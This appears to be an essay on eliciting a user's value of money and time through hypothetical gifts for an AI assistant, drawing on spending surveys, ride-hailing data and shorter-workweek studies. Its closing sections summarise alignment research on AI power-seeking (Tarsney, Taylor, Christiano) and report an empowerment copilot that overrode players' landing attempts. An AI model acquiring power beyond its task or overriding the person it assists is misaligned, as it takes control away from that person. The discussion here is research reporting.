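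Other comparisons found smaller errors in how much people said they would spend. Fuster and colleagues cite British surveys by Bunn and others in which people's answers about hypothetical income changes implied slightly less spending, on average, than their reports about real ones. They also cite American work on tax rebates in which people's spending plans closely matched their later reports. So the gap in the 2011 study may be unusually large, perhaps because the money came in small instalments.

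Where the answers in these cases were off, people mostly spent more than they had said they would. In surveys that ask people to put a price on something, however, they tend to overstate what they would pay, because they don't actually have to pay it. An assistant therefore shouldn't apply one correction to every kind of gift question. If it lowers a user's stated spending plans to correct for that exaggeration, it will make them less accurate.

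The tax-cut study sorted the money into spending, saving and debt, so a cleaner, a concert and a new kettle all count as spending. It therefore also doesn't show whether someone who says she would hire a cleaner goes on to hire one. This matters for the decision about the queue because a user might spend exactly as much as she predicted but buy something else. The assistant would then have the wrong inequality, even though an economist would count her answer as accurate.

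### How a gift changes the answer

People may treat a gift differently from the money they live on. The economist Richard Thaler uses the term *mental accounting* for the way people sort money into separate accounts, such as income and savings, and follow different rules for each. In his theory, people treat a small gain as income and spend most of it, but treat a large gain as wealth and spend little of it.

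Graziani and colleagues used mental accounting to explain their result. When workers made their plans, they may have pictured $1,000 for the year, which seemed large enough to save. The money then arrived $42 at a time, and they spent it like any other pay. The researchers also tested two other explanations, and found that weak self-control did not explain the gap and that changes in people's earnings or in the local economy explained at most a fifth of it. But they had no direct evidence of mental accounting either, and the published version, *Workers' spending response to the 2011 payroll tax cuts* (2016), calls the gap a puzzle.

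Evidence from other tax cuts is mixed. If people spend small instalments more freely than lump sums, a tax cut that arrives through paychecks should lead to more spending than a single cheque. Sahm and colleagues found the reverse for a 2009 tax credit paid that way, as Graziani and colleagues note. Only 13% of people said they would mostly spend the credit, compared with 23% to 30% for one-time payments around the same time. An assistant can avoid settling the matter by describing money in the form it would arrive in. A user who is thinking about a pay rise of $80 a month may give a different answer if asked about a gift of $960.

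The source of the money may matter less than the theory suggests. In an earlier survey of 1,293 people, Colarieti and colleagues described the imagined money to some people as a government payment and to others as something like a bonus, a gift or a lottery win. This made no significant difference to how people said they would use it. But all of these were unexpected extras, so the survey didn't compare a gift with ordinary pay. Some people do seem to make that distinction. Among the reasons for spending a windfall, some respondents agreed that they don't like selling assets to pay for things and that it is nice to have extra cash to spend more freely. Such a person might spend a $50 gift on a cleaning visit but refuse to sell $50 of shares for it, even with $50,000 invested.

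People may also respond differently to gains and losses. In the New York panel, 53% of people said they would cut their spending if they lost $500, but only 18% said they would increase it if they gained $500. On average, they would cut spending by 32% of the loss but raise it by only 7% of the gain. Colarieti and colleagues found almost no such difference over the first three months. People would raise spending by 16% of a $1,000 gain and cut it by 17% of an unexpected $1,000 expense. The form of the question may again explain why the results differ, because people can easily say that a gift would change nothing, but someone filling in a table has to put the money somewhere. An assistant that spends a user's money leaves her with less, so it should ask what she would cut back on if she had $500 less, as well as what she would add if she had $500 more.

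People are also less likely to say they would spend more if the money comes later or has to be repaid. When Fuster and colleagues asked about $500 that would arrive in three months, only 4% said they would spend more in the meantime. For a one-year, interest-free loan of $5,000, 8% said they would spend more, compared with 36% for a gift of the same amount. A user who hears "suppose you had another $5,000" may not know whether the assistant means a gift now, a future payment or a loan.

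Even the amount of money in a question can change the price people put on something else. Srivastava, Vul and Schrater, in *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, describe an experiment, which they attribute to Vlaev, in which people received either 40 or 80 units of money and could use it to avoid electric shocks of three strengths. The price people would pay to avoid the same shock changed with the amount they had received and with which other shock they had experienced alongside it.

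Suppose the assistant asks the user to imagine a gift of $20, and she says she would pay $6 of it to skip the half-hour queue. It then asks about a gift of $200, and she says $14. The express service costs $9, so her first answer implies that she should queue and her second that she should pay. Being richer can't explain much of the difference. If she already has $1,000 and the logarithmic curve holds, the larger gift should raise her price from $6 to only about $7. She more likely chose an amount that seemed reasonable for the size of the gift.

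Srivastava and colleagues take the shock experiment as evidence that people have no fixed values for things, and argue that utility functions are unlikely to describe value in any meaningful psychological sense. The assistant can accept the experiment without accepting those conclusions. It needs to know what the user would pay from her ordinary money, and an answer that depends on an imaginary $200 isn't a good guide to that. Checking her answers for consistency might not reveal the problem, because, as Srivastava and colleagues note, people's preferences can be reliable when the options come in the same form, even if they change readily with the form. If every question began with a gift of $200, her answers might agree with each other and all be too high. The assistant should vary the gift, and for a small purchase it could leave the gift out.

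### Small gifts and life-changing ones

Survey results differ on whether people would spend a larger or smaller share of a larger gift. In the New York panel, the average share rose from 7% of $500 to 12% of $5,000. In the survey by Colarieti and colleagues, the share fell. People said they would spend 42% of $1,000 over a year but 37% of a tenth of their yearly income, which was more than $1,000 for almost everyone. Fuster and colleagues report that Norwegian lottery winners also spent a smaller share of larger prizes.

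The table from the New York panel suggests how both patterns could arise. As the gift grew, more people would spend some of it, but those who did would spend a smaller share. The average goes up or down depending on which effect is stronger. Fuster and colleagues think that changing habits takes some effort, so many people won't bother for $500 but will for $5,000. People would also put more of a large gift into things that last, such as a car or a washing machine. A small gift therefore can't show how much a user wants a new washing machine, and a large one may reveal little about whether she wants to skip a queue.

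A large gift also distorts the exchange rate the assistant is trying to measure. Suppose a user has $1,000 and values an hour of her time at $16.67. On the logarithmic curve, a $50 gift raises that value to $17.50, and a $100 gift raises it to $18.33. The $100 gift makes the express service look worthwhile when, with the money she really has, it isn't. For someone with $10,000, the same gift would raise the rate by only 1%, so no single sum suits everyone.

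Colarieti and colleagues believe that their respondents predicted well because the questions were about everyday decisions, such as how to handle an unexpected $1,000, rather than rare events such as a lottery win. They didn't test this by asking about a jackpot, but it is plausible because most adults have dealt with a tax refund or a broken boiler, and very few have had to decide what to do with $5 million. To predict how she would spend that much, a user also has to imagine whether she would keep her job, where she would live and what her relatives would ask for. She may say that she would never queue again, and she could well be right, but that is no reason to spend $9 of her salary on skipping a queue.

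For questions about a household's general spending, the evidence is strongest for imagined gifts of about $500 to $2,500, though it is mostly about averages. If a user says how she would use the money, the assistant can take that as a reason to think she is more likely to use it that way, giving more weight to a plan to pay off debt than to a plan to save. For a question about a particular purchase, the assistant should keep the imagined gift close to the purchase price and small compared with the money she already has.

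## Do people use extra time as they say they would?

The queue at the city office would take the user half an hour, so the assistant could ask her about a gift of time instead of money. It could ask what she would do with a free half-hour on Thursday, or how much money would be as good to her. An assistant that already knows she earns $20 an hour after tax might skip both questions and assume that an hour is worth $20 to her.

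### When an hour is worth the wage

Every worker has a budget of money to spend and a budget of hours to divide between work and free time. With each extra hour of work, she trades an hour of free time for *w* dollars, where *w* is her hourly wage after tax.

With *h* and *d* as in the queue example, an extra hour at work adds *w* × *d* to her utility through her pay and takes away *h*. If the pay is worth more to her than the hour, she should work longer. As she does, dollars become less valuable to her and free hours more valuable, until

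*h* = *w* × *d*, which is the same as *h* / *d* = *w*.

At that point her value of time equals her wage. Economists have reasoned this way since Gary Becker's 1965 theory of how people allocate their time, which DeSerpa and others later extended. Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Time in the United States*, point out that these theories depend on how freely a person can move her time from one use to another. Many jobs have fixed hours, so a person's wage can be very different from the value she places on her time.

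Suppose she has 60 hours a week to divide between paid work and free time, earns $20 an hour after tax, and has no other income. Her utility is ln(weekly income) + ln(free hours). One more dollar adds about 1 divided by her weekly income to her utility, and one more free hour adds about 1 divided by her free hours, so her value of time is her weekly income divided by her free hours.

| Hours of paid work | Weekly income | Free hours | Value of one more free hour |
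|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $400 | 40 | $10 |
| 30 | $600 | 30 | $20 |
| 40 | $800 | 20 | $40 |

If she can choose her hours, she works 30 a week, and an hour is worth her hourly wage. If the only job available is 40 hours a week, an hour is worth twice her wage, because she has less free time than she would like and more money to buy some back. If she can only get 20 hours, an hour is worth half her wage. Her wage and preferences are the same in every case, but she should pay for the express service at 40 hours and queue at 20. A retired user's time is still worth something to her, even though she earns no wage.

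The wage can also mislead when an hour at work feels different from an hour in a queue. Let *e* be the utility she gets from an hour at work apart from the pay, and *q* the utility of an hour spent queueing. Both are negative if she dislikes them. If she can choose her hours, she works until *w* × *d* + *e* = *h*. Skipping an hour of queueing gives her a free hour and spares her the queue, which is worth *h* − *q*. In dollars, that comes to

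(*h* − *q*) / *d* = *w* + (*e* − *q*) / *d*.

If she finds work and queueing equally unpleasant, the last term is zero and her wage is the right figure. But suppose she earns $20 an hour, and would pay $2 to avoid the unpleasantness of an hour's work and $6 to avoid that of an hour's queueing. Avoiding the queue is then worth $24 an hour to her.

*Time Savings when Working from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2023) states the same two conditions for commuting. The after-tax wage is the right value for time saved on the commute if a person allocates her time freely and finds commuting as pleasant as working. The value is higher than the wage if the commute is long, unpredictable or congested, and lower if it is short, predictable and pleasant. Before using the wage as a first guess, an assistant should at least ask the user whether she could choose to work an hour more or less for pay.

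### What people pay to save time

Researchers can check the theory against real choices. People who open the Lyft app see a price and a waiting time, then decide whether to book a ride. In two experiments in 13 American cities, Lyft varied both at random. Some customers got the usual wait, while others waited at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer. The experiments covered 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million app sessions.

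Goldszmidt and colleagues found that a 1% higher price reduced bookings by about 0.59%, while a 1% longer wait reduced them by about 0.043%. A 1% longer wait therefore reduced bookings about as much as a 0.073% higher price. UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money—now, we know how much* gives the average wait as 3.08 minutes and the average price as $13.83, so 1% of the wait is 1.85 seconds and 0.073% of the price is about one cent. Paying one cent to avoid 1.85 seconds is equivalent to paying between $19 and $20 an hour, and Goldszmidt and colleagues report $19.38.

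The figure of $19.38 an hour is about 75% of the mean after-tax wage in those cities and about equal to the median. US government agencies have valued travel time at between a third and a half of the wage, which gives at most $14.20 an hour. An assistant using the official figure would have the average Lyft customer wait in the queue, while one using $19.38 would buy her the express service.

The assistant can't infer much about its own user from either average, and even one person's rate changes during the day. The estimated value of time was 50% higher in the morning and afternoon rush than at other times, 20% higher in city centres than in suburbs, and 10% higher on weekdays than at weekends. If her rate followed the same pattern, an hour worth $14 to her in the early afternoon would be worth $21 at rush hour, and the assistant should make opposite decisions about the queue at those two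 times. The estimates also rose with the length of the wait, so she may put a higher value on each minute of a half-hour queue than on each minute of a three-minute wait for a car. Some Lyft customers could answer emails or finish getting ready while they waited, so Goldszmidt and colleagues think their figure may be too low for waits that allow nothing else.

### Pricing time by asking

Researchers have also asked people to trade time against money directly. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed a nationally representative sample of research-active professors at major American universities about imaginary research grants. In one thought experiment, the professors imagined suddenly receiving a grant of random size and length and said how it would change their work. The other was a kind of matching question, which Myers and Tham used to estimate which combinations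 of size and length the professors found equally good.

They assumed that the utility of a grant is proportional to

*A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ),

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the duration, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if money matters more. Their estimate of γ was about 0.8. The average professor would give up about $50,000 to make a grant last a year longer, and a 1% larger grant was worth nearly four times as much as a 1% longer one.

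The price of an extra year, like the value of an hour, depends on what the person already has. The median real grant at these universities is $300,000 over three years. Under the estimated formula, a professor with that grant would give up only about $21,000 for a fourth year. Professors who could more easily get money elsewhere cared less about duration, as Myers and Tham had predicted.

Professors can be short of time even though they put a low price on an extra year to spend a grant. The extra year moves their deadline but adds no hours to their week, and a later deadline matters little if they expect to win another grant. Similarly, if an assistant asks "How much would more time be worth to you?", a busy user might say what a later deadline is worth when the assistant wants to know the value of an extra hour in her day.

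The grant survey did avoid a different misunderstanding. In the first thought experiment, Myers and Tham told the professors that the money could go to any research project, and that neither the amount nor the duration was negotiable. Otherwise some might have assumed they could ask for an extension later at no cost. The professors' reports of their salaries closely matched public records where these existed, so they seem to have answered at least that question honestly. But nobody tested their stated trade-offs against real ones, because a field experiment with research grants would have cost too much.

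Nov (2021), in *Interface Features and Users' Well-Being*, offered people the same feature in exchange for either money or time. Online participants divided a budget among up to 77 investment funds over ten rounds and earned a bonus that depended on their returns. In one experiment, 148 people could see how earlier participants had invested if they gave up a share of that round's bonus, which varied from 0% to 9%. In another, 117 people could see this if they accepted a time limit of between 20 and 200 seconds. The value people got from the feature depended on whether they had to give up money or time.

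This result would be hard to convert into dollars per hour, however, because a time limit doesn't affect someone who would have finished sooner. A person who decides in 50 seconds loses nothing by accepting a limit of 200 seconds. Similarly, skipping the queue wouldn't save the user half an hour if she had to wait in the building for a colleague anyway.

### What people did with time they received

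To see how people use extra money, economists can study tax rebates and lottery wins. The nearest equivalent for time is a law that shortens the working week. Japan reduced its standard week from 48 hours to 40 in stages between 1988 and 1997, and South Korea began moving from 44 hours to 40 in 2004. *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh, 2011) compares time diaries from before and after these changes. Tens of thousands of people had each recorded two days in blocks of 10 or 15 minutes.

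In both countries, the average adult worked 37 minutes a day less afterwards, or about 18 minutes less after adjusting for changes in the population such as age and education. In Japan, nearly two-thirds of the adjusted reduction went to leisure, about 12 minutes a day, including 8 minutes of television. In Korea, all of it went to personal maintenance, which covers sleep, meals and grooming. More than half went to hygiene and grooming, and only 3 minutes went to sleep. Lee and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the contrast, since the two surveys may have classified activities differently.

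They were more confident that people did not use the time for housework. Even that result is an average over all adults, including those whose hours never changed. In Japan, men did more housework and women did less. In *A Gift of Time* (Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh, 2012), the same economists estimated who the laws had actually affected. They again found that the Japanese workers used the time for leisure, but the Koreans did some more housework. These workers may also have lost overtime pay along with the overtime, so their extra time may have come with less income.

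People seem to use temporary gifts of time differently. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Hamermesh, which found that people spent a disproportionate share of the extra hour when the clocks go back on personal maintenance, mostly sleep. People know about that hour in advance, and it comes at night. One study found that when a downturn unexpectedly and temporarily cut people's working hours, they mostly did more housework. Another, covering a deeper recession, found that housework, personal maintenance and leisure increased by about the same amount.

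Working from home gave people extra time by removing their commute, without shortening their job. Aksoy and colleagues asked nearly 19,000 people in 27 countries, all of whom had worked mainly from home at some point in the pandemic, how they used the time this saved, which averaged 72 minutes a day. People said they used 40% of it (about 29 minutes) for their main job or a second one, 34% (24 minutes) for leisure and 11% (8 minutes) for looking after children or relatives. The other 11 minutes went to chores, shopping and home improvement. Women who lived with children under 14 gave about 11 minutes more to caregiving than otherwise similar women who didn't.

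The survey made people divide the time they saved among six uses, none of which was sleep, so anyone who stayed in bed for an extra half-hour had to report it as something else. This omission is serious because so much of the freed time in Korea went to personal maintenance. An assistant that offers a user a list of possible uses for an hour should include doing nothing in particular and let her add her own.

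None of these people had predicted how they would use the time. To test whether answers about a gift of time are accurate, researchers have to ask people first and then give them the time.

### A shorter week in Belgium

In 2019, Femma, a Belgian women's organisation, cut its full-time week from 36 hours to 30 for a year without cutting anyone's pay. De Vooght, Lievens and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Action Research Report 30-hour working week*. Before the change, the staff whose hours would fall said how they wanted to use the extra time and how they expected to use it. During the year, they said how they were using it. They also kept week-long diaries, twice before the change and twice during the year.

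| Activity | Staff who wanted more time for it | Staff who felt they had more time for it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relaxation | 83% | 43% |
| Sport and exercise | 70% | 34% |
| Time with partner | 63% | 25% |
| Housework | 25% | 29% |
| Caring for relatives and others | 20% | 31% |

The activities recorded in the diaries matched people's wishes even less. Among the staff who had worked 36 hours, paid work fell by just under five hours a week and work-related travel by more than two. Housework rose by 2 hours 40 minutes, more than any other activity, while leisure rose by 1 hour 20 minutes. Time spent on sport barely changed. One woman said she had spent her free hours mainly on childcare and chores, which she hadn't intended.

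Only 29% of the staff thought they were doing more housework. Many probably didn't notice the increase, since the diaries showed one in households with young children, with older children and with none, which makes it less likely that a few people doing much more had raised the average. If so, people can be wrong about how they use extra time even while they are using it, and the percentages from the working-from-home survey should be treated with some caution too.

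Femma's experiment was small. Only one employee was a man, most of the staff did office work with a lot of autonomy, and everyone knew that the arrangement would end after a year. The published percentages are also for the group as a whole, so they can't show whether the women who wanted to exercise more were the ones who did.

The questions may also explain part of the gap. Staff could say they wanted more time for relaxation, sport, their partner, a hobby and a course, but six hours a week would not have covered all of them. One said she "just wanted a lot" and couldn't fit it into one extra day. Asking how people would use a fixed number of hours would force them to choose. Asking what they expect instead of what they want also helps, though perhaps only a little. *Dreams versus reality* (Mullens, 2022), a separate analysis of the same experiment, describes the women's expectations as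 slightly more realistic than their wishes.

The women were mostly glad to have the extra time, even when they didn't use it as they had hoped. The former 36-hour staff rated their satisfaction with how they used it at 7.8 out of 10 in the spring and 7.5 in the autumn. Mullens found that some women came to treat housework as time for themselves, because it eased their minds. Others couldn't do what they had hoped because their family and friends were busy. A woman's answer can therefore be wrong about how she will use an extra hour and still be roughly right about how much she wants it.

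The diaries also show that a true answer to "What would you do with a free Friday?" can be misleading. Several women moved their cleaning, shopping and laundry from the weekend to their day off. Such a woman would answer that she would clean on Friday, and the assistant might conclude that she would gain very little. But she would gain a free Saturday for reading or a trip with her family. The assistant should ask what the extra time would let her do that she couldn't do otherwise.

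### Why hours are harder to predict than dollars

A free hour may be worth very different amounts to the same person on Thursday morning and Saturday night, even though $10 buys much the same things at both times. If the assistant asks her only what "an hour" is worth, she may think of a Saturday afternoon when the assistant is deciding about a Thursday morning. The differences in the Lyft results between rush hour and quieter periods suggest that this mismatch could easily change the answer by half.

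She also can't save an hour for later. She could save a gift of $500 or use it to pay off debt, but she has to use a free half-hour on Thursday when it comes, even if she only looks out of the window. This makes a gift of time more informative in one respect, since she can't answer "I'd save it". But her answer depends heavily on the circumstances of that half-hour, such as whether the shops are open, whether her friends are at work and how tired she is.

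She can partly get round this by moving chores. If she does the laundry on Friday, she frees two hours on Saturday. She can't do the same with half an hour between two meetings, and twelve such half-hours would be less useful than a six-hour day off to someone who wants to go to the coast. Femma's staff preferred large blocks. Of the 39 who reported their schedules, 21 chose four days of seven and a half hours, and only three chose five days of six hours. One explained that small pieces of free time tend to disappear into ongoing work, while a whole day is easier to protect. Long journeys to the office in Brussels also made short days less attractive, so the preference wasn't entirely about free time. It was unusual for staff to have this choice. Mullens and Glorieux (2024) note in *Reducing working hours* that in most experiments with shorter weeks the employer decides what form they take.

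A third difficulty is that next month usually looks emptier than it will be. A user who sees few appointments in her calendar for November may imagine spending a free afternoon at the swimming pool, but when November comes, her child is ill and the washing machine needs repairing. People can also overestimate their spare money, but a user can look up her bank balance and knows when her rent is due. She has no similar record of the hours she has already promised to other people. Femma's results are what one would expect if people overestimate their future free time, although they could also come from people wishing for more than they expected to get.

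### How to word a gift of time

The assistant can remove some of this uncertainty by describing the gift precisely. For the decision about the queue, it might ask, "Suppose you got out of the city office at 11 on Thursday instead of 11:30, and you knew this the evening before. How much money would be as good to you as that half-hour?" She then doesn't have to choose which half-hour to imagine, and because it falls this week, she knows roughly what else she has to do.

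She also needs to know how much notice she would get. With a day's notice she could arrange to meet a friend for coffee, but if she learned about the half-hour only at the front of the queue, she might spend it on her phone. The assistant should tell her how much notice she would really have. If it would buy the express service the night before, it should say so.

The question should also specify which duty the gift frees her from. A half-hour saved from a queue leaves her job as it was, so she may go back to the office early and work, as many people did with the time they saved on commuting. If the appointment falls within her paid hours and she can't leave work earlier, her employer may get most of the benefit. A half-hour off work with full pay is a different gift, and a half-hour off childcare is different again because somebody else has to look after the child. The question should also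 specify whether the gift comes once or every week. She might use a single free Friday to catch up on cleaning, but take up a sport if every Friday were free.

The length of a gift of time matters for the same reason that the size of a money gift does. The assistant shouldn't ask what a user would pay for a free eight-hour day and divide by sixteen to value half an hour. If she would pay $160 for the day, that suggests $20 an hour, or $10 for the half hour. But she may want the day for a trip she couldn't take in half an hour, and pay only $6, or $12 an hour, to skip a half-hour queue. She should then queue if skipping costs more than $6.

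For use questions, even a carefully worded gift of time is probably less reliable than a gift of money. In the American tax-cut study, individual workers' plans predicted their later reports to some extent. Femma published no such comparison for time, and its group results show people getting about half as much of what they wanted. In both cases, everyday needs took more of the gift than people had planned. Workers who meant to save their tax cut often spent it, and women who hoped for more leisure did more housework. The assistant should therefore expect a user's chores to take up part of any time it saves her, even if she doesn't mention them.

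A matching question about one particular half-hour this week avoids many of these problems, because the assistant needs to know only what the half-hour is worth to her, not how she will use it. It may well be as reliable as asking what she would pay for the express service, but none of these experiments tested a question like that. Until one does, the assistant should ask both questions, and buy the express service without asking anything further only if both answers put her time clearly above $18 an hour.

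## Which other resources can serve, and what makes a resource dependable?

An assistant could ask the user to imagine a gift of almost anything, such as a day without back pain, an afternoon of good concentration or a favour from her boss. Her answers might reveal values that her answers about money and time don't. But these resources are harder to measure, and there is much less evidence on whether people answer such questions accurately.

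A gift question is more likely to get a dependable answer if:

1. the user often trades the resource for other things;
2. the resource divides finely;
3. it has many uses;
4. the gift is small compared with what she already has;
5. receiving it wouldn't change her beliefs or aims;
6. the assistant can check her answer against what she does.

### Evidence and argument behind the tests

The evidence is strongest for keeping the gift small. In the surveys about money, people's answers changed with the size of the gift. In the experiment with electric shocks, the price people put on avoiding the same shock also changed with the size of the gift.

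There is less evidence that people answer better about things they often trade. Colarieti and colleagues suggest something similar about everyday decisions but didn't test it.

The resource should be easy to divide into small amounts so that the assistant can make offers close to the rate it is testing. If the assistant could offer only whole days off, it would struggle to find out whether half an hour in a queue is worth $9. Time can be divided into minutes, but the Belgian experiment suggested that a short period may be worth less than its proportional share of a longer one.

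The case for choosing a resource with many uses rests on argument alone. If the assistant offers the user money instead of a cinema voucher, it learns how she ranks films against everything else she could buy, not just how much she likes them.

The claim that the gift should not change the user's aims also rests on argument rather than empirical findings. If a gift would change what she wants, her answer may describe the preferences she would have after receiving it, but the assistant is acting for her as she is now.

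Checking what she does lets the assistant notice when her answers are inaccurate. The American tax-cut study could compare each worker's plan with what that worker later reported. For most other resources, nobody keeps the records needed for such a comparison.

The table applies the tests to six resources. Some of the entries for money and time are research findings, and the rest are judgements.

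| Resource | Familiar trades | Divides finely | Many uses | Gift can be small | Leaves aims alone | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if small | Yes, from purchases |
| Time | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if small | Partly, from diaries |
| Effort and attention | Yes | No, it has no unit | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| Health | Sometimes | For minor ailments | Yes | For minor ailments | Often not | Sometimes, from spending on treatment |
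| Influence over others | Rarely | No | Depends on whom | Hard to tell | Doubtful | Rarely |
| Open options | Sometimes | Partly | Depends on the option | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes, from refundable tickets |

### Effort, health, influence and open options

People trade effort all the time, but they can't say how many units of it a task takes, so the assistant can compare tasks instead. Suppose the user could get her document either by filling in an online form, which takes ten minutes of concentration, or by queueing for thirty minutes with her phone. If she would rather queue, she minds a minute of the form at least three times as much as a minute of the queue. The assistant should then hesitate to save her time by giving her forms to fill in, even if she values her time highly.

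Asking a user how she would use extra attention can also show her priorities. If she had one more hour of good concentration this afternoon, she might finish her tax return. If she had an extra hour when she was tired, she might watch television. An assistant that asked only about "a free hour" could get either answer.

Health is harder to use because it affects the value of everything else. If the user's back stopped hurting, she might not mind standing in a queue, and would pay less to skip it. A gift of health can therefore change the exchange rate the assistant is trying to measure. The problem is smaller for minor ailments. Someone who gets a headache every week knows what a day without one is like, and may already pay for tablets. Health economists do ask about serious illness, for example how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain condition. That is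 a matching question in years of life, but few people have ever made such a trade, and an assistant could hardly check the answer.

A hypothetical gift of influence over other people can reveal wishes that a gift of money can't. A woman who wants her brother to forgive her won't mention it in her plans for $100, but she might if the assistant asked, "Suppose your brother would agree to one thing you asked. What would it be?" The assistant should still interpret her answer carefully, because she probably wants him to forgive her freely, and forced forgiveness might be worth nothing to her. Influence also has no natural unit, and one person's gain is often another's loss, so it is hard to say how much of a colleague's freedom a "small" gift of influence would take away.

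People sometimes pay to keep an option open. Suppose a user is buying a $150 train ticket and would pay up to $30 more for one she can return for a full refund. If she is neutral about risk and the cheaper ticket would be worthless to her if her plans changed, she must think there is about a 17% chance that they will, because a one-in-six chance of getting $180 back is worth $30. But she might think the chance is only 10% and pay the extra for peace of mind. How much she would pay to keep an option open depends on both how likely she thinks she is to need it and how much she would then want it, so the assistant has to ask about one of these separately.

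### Taylor's solar panels

The assistant could ask fewer questions if some resources were useful for nearly every aim. It could collect those for the user and let her decide later how to use them. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano uses a similar idea to define his problem. He wants to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can serve other values. But there might be a gap even if nothing were wrong with the systems, because human values might be harder to satisfy than some others. He therefore compares systems by how well they pursue the instrumental subgoals that many values share. He thinks solving the problem for these subgoals alone would be good news for safety, because most catastrophic scenarios involve AI systems failing to pursue them effectively for us.

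Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, qualifies this claim in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. She argues that these subgoals are mostly about gaining power, but that power has several dimensions, and some kinds of power are more useful for some values than for others.

In her example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. People disagree about which, and no evidence will settle it. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue. A single number can't describe how powerful each person is, because someone with only green-absorbing panels will have plenty of energy under a green sun and none under a blue one.

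If the user expects a green sun, her AI system should buy green panels. If the system can't find out what she expects, it can divide her money between the colours in the same proportion as everyone else. Suppose people spend $100,000 on panels, including $1,000 of hers, and 60% of the total goes to green ones. The system spends $600 on green panels and $400 on blue. She owns 1% of the green panels ($600 of $60,000) and 1% of the blue panels ($400 of $40,000). Whichever colour the sun turns, she produces 1% of the energy, so her position relative to everyone else stays the same.

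The system does this without asking her anything, though it needs information about what other people are buying. Taylor extends the idea to discount rates, which describe how much people care about later times compared with earlier ones. If a system can estimate how patient the user's competitors are, it can acquire resources for her on the same schedule and keep her from falling behind them at any date. Taylor's examples of competitors include AI systems with their own goals.

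With copying, the user gives up the benefit of her own opinion. Suppose she is 90% sure that the sun will turn green. If the system spent all of her $1,000 on green panels, she would have about 1.7% of the energy under a green sun and none under a blue one. Her expected share would be about 1.5%, compared with the 1% she gets from copying. Taylor accepts that copying is worse than acting on a definite belief, but defends it because it leaves the user no worse off than before. If the user has a view, the assistant could learn it with one use question: "If you had another $100 to spend on solar panels, which kind would you buy?"

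Copying also protects only her relative position. That makes sense in a competition, but a household running a fridge needs a certain amount of electricity, regardless of its share of the total. The method also requires a budget that the system can split. For example, if 60% of people at the city office pay for the express service, the assistant can't buy 60% of it.

### Can an assistant rank options by power?

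*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines mathematically how far different goals favour the same kinds of power. The paper is about AI agents, but its proofs apply to anyone who maximises *expected utility*, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney assumes that an observer knows almost nothing about the agent's goals, so any pattern of utilities is as likely as the same pattern shuffled among the outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

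Part of Christiano's claim still holds, because any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer a situation that extends what it can do in every direction. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might extend an agent's options in this way, but he adds that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

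He then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will prefer when their goals are unknown. The proof works for three or more outcomes. As an example with four, suppose the user has won a holiday in one of four cities and can choose between two vouchers. One lets her rule out a city, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. The other lets her raise the chance of one city to a half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the rest.

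| Voucher | She likes every city but one | She likes only one city |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a city | Certain to get a city she likes | 1/3 chance |
| Favour a city | 5/6 chance | 1/2 chance |

Someone who is easy to please should take the first voucher, and someone who is hard to please should take the second, so no single measure of power ranks the vouchers correctly for both people. An assistant that doesn't know which kind of person its user is can't tell from the vouchers alone which is better for her, but it can ask her which one she would like.

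Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No expected utility maximiser could be in a better situation, and getting close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks his results will predict more about AI agents that have a good chance of gaining such power. The results may predict much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power and seeking power can rule out a quiet, private life. An assistant that assumed its user wanted more influence at work could easily be wrong.

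Even where most aims call for the same resources, the assistant can't settle the decision about the queue without knowing how much money the user would give up for free time. She wants more of both, but the express service would save her half an hour and cost her $9.

### Assistance by empowerment

Some researchers have tried to build assistants that give a person more options without inferring what they want. They use a measure called *empowerment*, which is higher when a person's actions have more influence over what happens next. In the simplest case, it is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could reach. If she can reach eight, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

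Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate the idea with a robot that controls several doors. Opening a door gives the person more empowerment only if she can fit through it and it leads somewhere she couldn't already go. They tested the method on a simulated person trapped by blocks on a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. They compared this assistant with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. These are the results when four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid.

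| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made any more progress. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but the person it helped took nearly twice as many steps as one whose assistant had a short, correct list of goals. An assistant that can talk to its user can often get such a list by asking, so these results support empowerment more strongly where asking is impossible.

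Du and colleagues also tested a rough substitute for empowerment with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program adjusted the player's controls without seeing the flags. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot that had learned to increase their control over the craft, compared with 17% with one that hadn't. Both copilots had also been rewarded for successful landings during training, so the study didn't test empowerment alone. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player's attempts to land and make the craft hover, because a hovering craft has many possible futures.

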